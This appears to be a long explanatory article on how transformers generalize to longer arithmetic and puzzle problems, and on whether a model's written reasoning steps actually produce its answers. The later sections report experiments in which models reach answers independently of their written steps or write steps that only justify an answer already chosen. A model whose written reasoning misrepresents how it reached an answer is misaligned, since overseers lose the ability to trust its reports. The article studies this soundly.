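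Zhou and colleagues found better evidence for the conjecture by using it to improve how networks add. Addition is hard to express in RASP-L because the network has to find matching digits, and because carries move from right to left while the network writes from left to right. The researchers put a letter before each digit to mark its place and reversed the answer, so 54 + 37 = 91 became a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9. Most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry had to pass through every column, as in 381 + 619 = 1,000.

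Networks trained with the letters but without the reversal still generalized to longer random sums, but they failed completely when the chain of carries was longer than any in training. Random sums rarely contain such chains, so testing on them seldom reveals this failure. Training on sums with a balanced mix of short and long chains largely fixed it.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues bears on Kripke's point that any finite set of answers fits many functions. A network was trained to detect whether all 20 bits of an input were 1, but the last five were always 1 in training, so it could have learned to ignore them. When the researchers put a 0 among those five, the network still answered correctly every time. Checking every bit is the simpler program for a transformer, since one attention step can look for a 0 anywhere, while ignoring five positions would take extra work. The function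 a network learns from a set of examples therefore depends partly on the kind of network.

### Lining up the digits

Zhou and colleagues' letters help because a transformer has trouble matching digits that belong in the same column. Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so developers usually give each token a position code. A simple code numbers the tokens from the start of the text. The distance between two matching digits then grows with the length of the numbers, and a network trained on short sums hasn't been trained to match digits that far apart.

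Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave the same position number to all digits with the same place value. For 653 + 49 = 702, they pad the numbers with zeros and reverse the answer:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

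The three units digits (3, 9 and 2) all have position 8. The starting number, here 6, is random in training, so the network also trains on the high position numbers it needs for long sums. After training on sums of up to 30 digits, networks added 200-digit numbers with more than 95% accuracy, and training on sums of up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit numbers.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, independently used a similar code and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on at most 20 digits. Their best networks were looped transformers, which run the same layer many times and so come closer to having a loop. Ordinary transformers still have trouble extending even binary addition to longer numbers unless the digits carry place markers, according to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers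 via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026).

These experiments also show that training may not find a solution that a network can represent. Cho and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add extremely long numbers. A six-layer network can represent everything that a one-layer network can, yet their six-layer network did slightly less well on longer sums than their one-layer network, perhaps because the extra layers let it learn shortcuts. McLeish and colleagues cite earlier networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Some were nearly perfect on 100-digit sums, and others got every 90-digit sum wrong.

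The position code does part of the addition for the network, since lining up the digits is a step in the column method. Cho and colleagues say they want to build the structure of the task into the network. But the network still had to learn the digit sums and the carries, and it applied them to numbers several times longer than any in training. Its earlier failures were therefore mostly failures to line up the digits. Misalignment was also a common error when leading language models added long numbers, so some of their failures may have the same cause.

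The best position code depends on the task. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) tested 25 combinations of codes and tasks in very small networks, at three times the training length, and only four generalized to that length. With rotary coding, which many language models use, networks could still find a token at a fixed distance, but they failed at copying, where the distance grows with the input.

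### Multiplication without written steps

Multiplication is a harder case, because small networks trained in the ordinary way fail even at the length they trained on. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* compares two copies of a two-layer network with four attention heads. Both trained on the same 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, about one in a thousand of all such pairs.

The researchers trained one copy of the network on only problems and answers. For the other copy, they also included written working at first, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until none was left and the network had to answer directly. The second copy got all 1,000 test problems right. The first copy got about 1% right, although 81% of its individual digits were correct.

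The two copies have the same design, so a network of this size can represent a method for four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training didn't produce one. The copy trained that way quickly learned the first digit and last two digits of the product, then one more, and never learned the four in the middle. Deng and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern in larger models.

For 8,331 × 5,015, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on three partial products: 3 × 5 = 15, 3 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 0 = 0. They add up to 18, and a carry of 1 from the tens makes 19, so you write 9 and carry 1. In the successful network, attention heads in the first layer each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier token. Heads in the second layer then collected the stored information for each column. The researchers could also read the running total, 19 in this example,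 fairly accurately from the successful network's activity, but not from the other network's.

That shows where the information is, but not that the network depends on it. The researchers got stronger evidence by training a new copy without any written working but with a second goal, which was to predict the running total from the network's activity at each digit of the answer. Accuracy rose to 99%. A control with an equally detailed but irrelevant goal would rule out that any extra guidance helps. Still, ordinary training probably fails because nothing rewards the network for working out the total before it can use it.

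Deng and colleagues saw no sign that their models used partial products, and this network suggests that the cause was the training, not the architecture. "Can't" in the paper's title is too strong, since the paper mentions a two-billion-weight model that reached 95% after fine-tuning. Every problem had four-digit numbers, so the experiment doesn't test length generalization, and the network may have learned a separate routine for each of the eight columns.

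### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the digits that depend on each other in multiplication are far apart because the numbers are written in a line. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves neighbouring digits. Wei therefore disputes the usual diagnosis that multiplication is hard because each digit of the answer depends on distant digits.

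Wei's method uses binary numbers and starts from a grid that holds the product of every pair of bits. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111, the products for each column of the answer add up to 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, from right to left. The 2 becomes 0 with a carry of 1, which turns the next column into a 2, and so on until the answer is 100011, or 35. On the grid, values move diagonally into a single column while carries move along it, so each cell needs information only from the cells next to it.

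A network with 321 weights learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly to larger grids, it got every test product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length. Transformers and other networks on the same grid predicted single steps perfectly but failed beyond the training range when they had to repeat the steps.

This is the longest extension in any of these studies, but the network also had the most help. The grid already contains all the partial products, which the successful transformer had to compute and store. The network was trained on the correct result of every step, and an outside program repeated the rule and rounded the values to whole numbers each time. The network itself learned only to shift and carry in binary. Wei's results support the narrower claim that layout can make a simple procedure look difficult,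 but they don't show that a network would find the procedure from problems and answers alone.

Wei's smaller networks also show that learning a general rule can depend heavily on luck. With 81 weights, three of ten training runs produced a rule that worked on longer problems. With 161 weights, nine did, and with 321, all ten did. The smallest network could evidently represent such a rule, but it usually didn't learn one.

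### Networks with a notebook

Researchers can also supply a memory instead of a layout. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state-space models, an alternative to transformers. A transformer can look back at all the text so far, while a state-space model keeps a summary of fixed size. Malach and colleagues proved that such a model can't solve problems whose answers keep getting longer, even if it writes out its reasoning, because a fixed memory has a limited number of states.

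They then gave the models pointers that could move left or right through the text, one token at a time, and read what was there. The models trained on complete records of a procedure, including every pointer movement. Mamba, a state-space model, learned from sums of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The table shows the largest size at which each model scored above 5% on other tasks:

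| Task | Largest training size | Mamba | Pythia, a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 20 digits (79%) |
| Multiplying by a one- or two-digit number | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 14 digits (12%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 discs | 12 discs (49%) | 8 discs (100%) |

The 49% success rate on the 12-disc Tower of Hanoi is better than it looks, because 12 discs take about 16 times as many moves as eight. If errors were independent, that rate would mean about one error in 5,700 moves. But it comes from the best of ten training runs, and the differences between runs show that training doesn't reliably produce the method.

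Here too the researchers supplied the algorithm, and the network learned to carry it out. They also proved that a learner that only matches strings against its training data can carry out any computable procedure at any length, given the right examples and an external memory, so the network itself may need to do very little. As in the column method, a table of small steps becomes a general procedure once something repeats them.

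Training on the intermediate steps seems important. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), networks trained only on final answers scored close to chance at twice the training length in every setting.

### A solver that fails on easy boards

A method can also fail on problems shorter than those in training. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small GPT model on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data were a million random boards, each with a list of moves from a solving program.

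The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it made exactly the same moves as the program would have. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it hadn't memorized the solutions. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from solved, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

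Bhatia attributes this to the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million boards would probably include none. But every solution in the data passes through a board that is one move from the end. The model handles that position almost perfectly when it gets there after dozens of moves, but fails when it starts there. A solver that chose each move from the board alone would do equally well in both cases, so the model's choice must also depend on how far into a solution it is, or on the earlier moves.

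The model has therefore learned something much more general than a table of boards, but not the program's full procedure. It resembles the quus function, with the threshold at the easy end. Zhou and colleagues' condition that training data be varied would predict this kind of failure. In their counting task, networks trained on sequences of only one length didn't generalize to longer ones at all. Adding some nearly solved boards to Bhatia's training data would show whether the gap closes after a few examples or the model has to learn each level of difficulty separately.

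### From small networks to large ones

Some small networks can solve problems longer than those they trained on, which shows that transformers can learn a general method but not that GPT-5.5 or Claude has learned one. Most of these networks used special position codes, reversed digits or step-by-step training for a single task. A language model usually reads and writes numbers with the leading digit first, often in blocks of several digits, and uses the same position code for every task.

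Failures on these tests don't transfer directly to large models either, because a large model can write out its steps. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that a transformer can in theory simulate any computation if it can write enough intermediate steps. A reasoning model can therefore usually represent the algorithm, but it still has to learn it in training, and its written steps have to stay accurate as the text grows.

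Some limits on length generalization seem to survive training on huge amounts of text. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained language models on retrieval and copying tasks for which theory predicts whether a transformer can handle inputs longer than those it trained on. The models were better at finding the token to the right of a given one than the token to its left, and the paper traced this to a difference in the strength of the circuits involved. It concludes that pretraining strengthens some abilities but doesn't remove the basic limits. This makes the small-network results relevant to large models, at least when they answer without writing out intermediate steps.

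The larger obstacle is that nobody outside the companies knows how long the problems in their models' training data were. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) cites work by Jelassi and colleagues in which a small number of long training examples substantially improved performance on long inputs. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the length of the training examples determines how far a model extrapolates. If a model's training text includes a few worked 50-digit sums, its success on other 50-digit sums rules out stored answers but isn't length generalization, because the model has already seen sums of that length.

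Success on very long problems therefore can't show how far beyond its training a commercial model's method works. Models with published training data allow a proper test. Researchers could search the data for the longest worked sum, test the model on longer sums with and without long chains of carries, and then add a few longer examples to the training data to see how much the maximum length it can solve changes.

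## Whether the steps a model writes produce its answer

Large models mostly solve long problems by writing out the steps. Even when those steps follow a correct procedure, the text alone can't show that the model used it to reach the answer. Many of GPT-3's correct multiplication answers in *Faith and Fate* came with faulty steps, and Claude described carrying a 1 in a sum that it had apparently done another way. A model could also work out an answer in its layers and then write steps that lead to it.

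To test whether a model's written steps produce its answer, researchers change a step and check whether the rest of the text changes with it. They also compare the text with the network's internal activity to find out what the model has already computed.

### Changing a number in the middle of a sum

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B sums of two three-digit numbers, which it may be able to do with or without written steps. When it writes steps, the model adds the hundreds, tens and ones of the second number in turn. For 347 + 285, it would write 347 + 200 = 547, 547 + 80 = 627 and 627 + 5 = 632, then copy 632 into its answer.

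Suppose the researchers change the second step to begin "647 + 80 =". A model that calculates from the text should continue with 727, while one that gets the running total from somewhere else should write 627. Across 256 sums and five places in the text, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even where it only had to copy the finished sum, it gave the original one about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in those cases the model had reached its answer independently of the steps. But the original problem was still in the text, so the model could also have recalculated the sum when it wrote the answer.

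The researchers then let the model keep writing after the change, and sorted 60 of the continuations by hand:

| What the model did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | Questions 112 + 100 = 812 and changes it to 212 |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | Gives 252 + 175 as 827 |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | Rewrites 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325 |
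| Reasoned with the error but gave the right answer | 13.3% | Reaches 601 in its steps and answers 901 |

Kang and colleagues treat the last two rows as justifications of an answer the model already had. This is convincing for the jump from 601 to 901 but less clear for the cancelling step, since the model could have found 325 by subtracting 175 from 500, without knowing the sum.

Most importantly, the researchers found that changing a step also changes how the model uses it. When adding the tens, the model followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time. This rose to 73.3% when the researchers forced it to use attention patterns recorded on unaltered sums. Patterns recorded on other altered sums gave 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the rise. The model apparently detects that a number is wrong and draws on other parts of the text instead. So in ordinary use, the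 written step probably matters much more than the 21.1% figure suggests.

### How much of the text could go?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored every step in a model's reasoning by its effect on the answer. They stop the model right after a step, ask for its final answer and record the probability of the answer it gave with its full reasoning. They repeat this with small changes to the numbers in the step, in the earlier steps, or in both. The score is

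TTS = ½ × ( |P(intact, original) − P(intact, changed)| + |P(altered, original) − P(altered, changed)| )

Here "intact" or "altered" describes the earlier steps, and "original" or "changed" describes the step itself. If the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.94, 0.60 and 0.20, the score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205. The model hardly uses this step when the earlier ones are intact, but relies on it when they are altered.

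On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative.

That label is too strong for early steps in a long calculation. Suppose a model multiplies 347 by 285 and begins with 347 × 5 = 1,735. If the researchers stop it there and ask for the product, it will probably fail whether or not they have changed the 1,735. The step then scores close to zero, even though the final total depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

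Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But later steps often repeat earlier results, so a model given a finished solution may be able to do without a step that it needed when writing it. A training experiment gives better evidence. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened solutions, its solutions to MATH problems fell from 732 to 488 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but the solutions became about 33% shorter, so about a third of the text was unnecessary on these problems.

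### Seven ways to disturb a solution

A model can also recover from a bad step because it reads the step and rejects it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) studied recovery in nine open reasoning models, using 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut off each solution at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes and let the model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

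The table describes the changes and shows how much each one lengthened or shortened the solutions of two models, a large one and the smallest in the study. The lengths are for mathematics and exclude the inserted text.

| Change | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +8% | +14% |
| Reword all the reasoning so far | −44% | −37% |
| Scatter random characters through a step | +6% | +111% |
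| Replace a step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +167% | +665% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% | +32% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +18% | +66% |
| Replace a step with reasoning about another topic | +35% | +146% |

Most of the models recovered from wrong steps almost every time. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B answered correctly in 99.8% of continuations after one wrong step and in 99.1% after five wrong steps separated by paragraphs of its own reasoning. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. But every model had already solved all the problems without interference, so recovery would probably be less common on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

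Inserting a paragraph about the American Civil War more than doubled the length of a solution, so the models evidently respond to the text already written. After a disturbance, they often wrote "Wait" and questioned the previous step, and adding that word for them helped. When the researchers inserted reasoning about another topic early in a logic problem, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems on which the models were robust by 20.5 percentage points on average.

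Rewording lowered accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to preserve all the information. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Sentences expressing doubt made up 15.3% of ordinary reasoning but 7.6% of what the models wrote after the rewording. Earlier text has a similar influence on models that make more errors after seeing their own. Rewording also lost some information, since GPT-5.1 judged that 7% of a sample of reworded mathematics solutions were not equivalent to the originals.

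von Recum and colleagues also let one model continue another's disturbed solution. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's text. The smallest model managed 67.1% with QwQ-32B's text and 65.3% with its own. Since the researchers made the switch 30% of the way through, most of the work was still to come, and its success depended on the model doing it much more than on the text it inherited.

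### Steps that belong to another maze

In all these experiments, researchers disturbed models that had learned from mostly sensible text. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead trained networks on steps unrelated to the problem they were paired with. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, and the steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm.

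A* gives each cell it reaches a score f = g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. A cell five moves from the start, and two columns and three rows from the goal, has a score of 5 + 5 = 10. A* keeps a list of the cells it has reached, explores the one with the lowest score, adds its neighbours to the list and repeats until it gets to the goal. The written trace records every addition and exploration, so a program can check whether each step is legal.

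The researchers trained networks of about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some networks learned from the mazes and their correct paths alone. Others also learned to write the A* trace before the path. For a last group, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a trace from a different maze. They tested each network on 1,000 new mazes of each type:

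| Traces in training | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | Not reported |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The networks in each column were trained and tested on the same type of maze. The advantage of mismatched traces also held on an unfamiliar type. After training on mazes with random walls, the network with mismatched traces solved 95.4% of cave-like mazes, compared with 62.1% for the network with correct traces.

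None of the traces written by the networks in the bottom row was valid for the maze it accompanied. These networks therefore almost certainly found the path in their layers, not by searching in their text. Yet learning to write a trace raised accuracy from 10% to 83% on mazes without loops. One possible reason is that each extra token adds a forward pass, which can do some of the computation needed to solve the maze, whatever the token is. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes a similar finding from New York University that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

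But dots can't replace every calculation. A result that the network reaches in its last layer can return to the first layer only through the token it writes. A dot carries no result, so a row of dots lets the network do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Finding a path through these mazes evidently doesn't take more sequential steps than the layers allow, but keeping a running total of hundreds of numbers may.

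The networks trained on correct traces are harder to interpret. On familiar types of maze, they produced a fully valid trace for 97.7% of their correct paths through mazes without loops and 81.1% of those through mazes with random walls. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize that these figures are below 100%, which they would reach if a correct path required a correct search. But this standard is strict, because a single illegal operation makes a whole trace invalid, even if the search still reaches the goal. The researchers also didn't alter these networks' traces to see whether the paths changed. Their results show that a network can learn to do without meaningful steps, but not that a network with meaningful steps ignores them.

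Two further results do suggest that traces and answers are only loosely connected. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised the accuracy of the random-wall network from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the network trained on mazes without loops, this share stayed at about 98%. When networks trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens were tested on mazes that needed up to 4,500, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% within the training range to 51.8% on the longest problems. A constant error rate per token would have lowered the share only to about 78%, so the networks imitated the search less well beyond the lengths they had trained on.

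Models may rely more on the steps they write when their training data contains no errors. The blog post *emergent reasoning* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on error-free steps depended heavily on the steps they wrote, and changing one written expression usually changed the next. This dependence remained when the training data contained some errors, but changed once the errors passed a critical level. Traces from other mazes are an extreme case, because a network that relied on them would learn nothing about its own maze.

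### What the network knows before it writes

A model's internal activity shows more directly what happens before the text appears. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2 on invented school mathematics problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. All arithmetic was modulo 23 to keep the calculations easy.

The training solutions contained only the steps needed for the answer. For example, one problem defines X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. The solution calculates X = 5 and Y = 7 and never mentions E. To write this, a model must determine at the start that Y depends on X but not on E. The network nearly always left out unnecessary steps, even in problems with more steps than any in its training.

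Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's activity which quantities the answer required. When the network had read the question but not yet written anything, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time for problems with 15 operations, the most the network had seen in training, and 94.7% of the time for problems with 23. The method worked much less well on an untrained network, so the information came from what the network had learned and not just from fitting the classifier.

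So the network had determined what to calculate before it wrote its first step. The experiment doesn't show whether it had also calculated the values, because the classifier for values only had to report a quantity after the written solution had computed it. Before that, the correct response was "not yet known". The experiment supports the view that the layers determine what to calculate and the written steps do the calculating.

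A classifier can find information that the network doesn't use, but the network's mistakes make that less likely here. When Ye and colleagues changed which quantity a problem asked for, the network sometimes included an unnecessary quantity in its solution. In 51% to 84% of those cases, depending on the size and format of the problem, the classifier had already marked that quantity as necessary. The evidence would be stronger if altering the plan inside the network changed the written solution to match.

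In much larger models, how early the answer is settled depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the text written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with the models' internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, a classifier could predict the final answer from this activity long before another model could infer it from the text. On hard science questions, the gap was much smaller. Stopping the models once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. Changes of direction in the text, such as going back on an earlier step, appeared almost only in responses where the internal answer also shifted a great deal, so those passages probably reflected real changes in the models' computation.

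### Calculation, aid or imitation

These results are consistent with several accounts of what the written steps do. In the most literal account, the steps are the computation. In each forward pass, the model reads the last result, performs a small step and writes down the next result. This account fits tasks that need more steps than the model's layers can perform in one pass. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, no model could multiply even two small matrices without writing out the steps, and Pai and Xian's model soon lost track of where it was in the MD5 computation when they removed its earlier reasoning.

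*State over Tokens* (2025) treats the tokens a model writes as the stored state of a computation, carried from one forward pass to the next. It argues that people should not interpret that state by reading the tokens as English. The tokens could therefore be essential to producing the answer even if they describe the method poorly.

A model could also take what is useful from the text and work out the rest in its layers, as GPT-OSS-20B seems to do with three-digit sums. In *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) found that giving a model an explanation with all its words shuffled was much better than giving it none. The model can't have followed the shuffled argument, but the text still contained relevant words, which for arithmetic would include any intermediate results.

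Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose group ran the maze experiments, thinks that the text mostly imitates the form of reasoning. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), his group objects to treating phrases such as "aha" as signs of insight and the length of the text as a measure of effort. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. The extra text makes a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling a few words can jog a person's memory.

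That would explain why irrelevant traces help with mazes. It is a less natural explanation of GPT-5's success at adding lists of more than 2,000 numbers, because a memory aid without the right subtotals would be of little use there. The accounts may hold for different tasks. The text can be largely unnecessary when a model can find the answer in a few forward passes, but otherwise some part of the text has to hold the intermediate results. Researchers could check this by repeating Kang and colleagues' experiment on sums of increasing length, with attention fixed to its ordinary pattern. If the literal account is right for long sums, the model should follow altered numbers more often as the sums become too long to do without writing.

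### What new proofs rule out

AI systems in 2026 have also solved mathematical problems that were open when the systems were trained. In May, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 of the company's AI agents had taken 88 hours to find a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

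A system can't look up a proof that nobody has written, so these results show that stored answers don't fully explain what such systems do. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes credit for the Navier–Stokes result, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. But even a system that starts with someone else's method has to turn it into a proof.

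It is harder to rule out that models combine stored fragments. Kambhampati suggests that models learn what the steps of a solution look like and combine them into a result that someone can then verify. Mathematicians also build proofs from known pieces, so the disagreement is about how far a model can depart from the arrangements it has seen. Solving a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades probably requires a large departure, but nobody outside the companies can measure how large, because the training data are private.

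A model can give the right total for a sum after faulty working, but the steps of a proof are the answer, and a proof checker rejects the whole proof if one of them doesn't follow. A proof that passes is logically valid however the system found it, but the reasoning text written beforehand may not have contributed to it in the way it appears to. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons "like a human would", and that anyone can look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI's published version is a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model, so outsiders can't alter the original steps or compare them with the network's activity.

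A proof also doesn't show what happens in each forward pass. The network could produce the same line by recalling a lemma, estimating which approach is promising, or carrying out an exact calculation.

Solving an open problem is also weak evidence of reliability, particularly when a system can make many attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly find a proof at least once in 10,000 independent attempts, and a checker can pick it out. The same model would nearly always fail on a single attempt. The unit distance result is better evidence of the model's own ability, since Quanta Magazine reports that the model solved the problem in one shot, but one problem is not enough to estimate a success rate.

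Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants AI systems to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not people call it reasoning. Bubeck considers the Apple team's puzzle results obsolete and attributes them to a training quirk that models have not had since GPT-5.5. He may be right about those puzzles, but the essay gives no new scores for them. Koplow and colleagues' hidden-formula task requires thousands of simple checks at its largest size. Two leading models of 2026 solved almost none of the task unless they used code, which let them solve nearly all of it.
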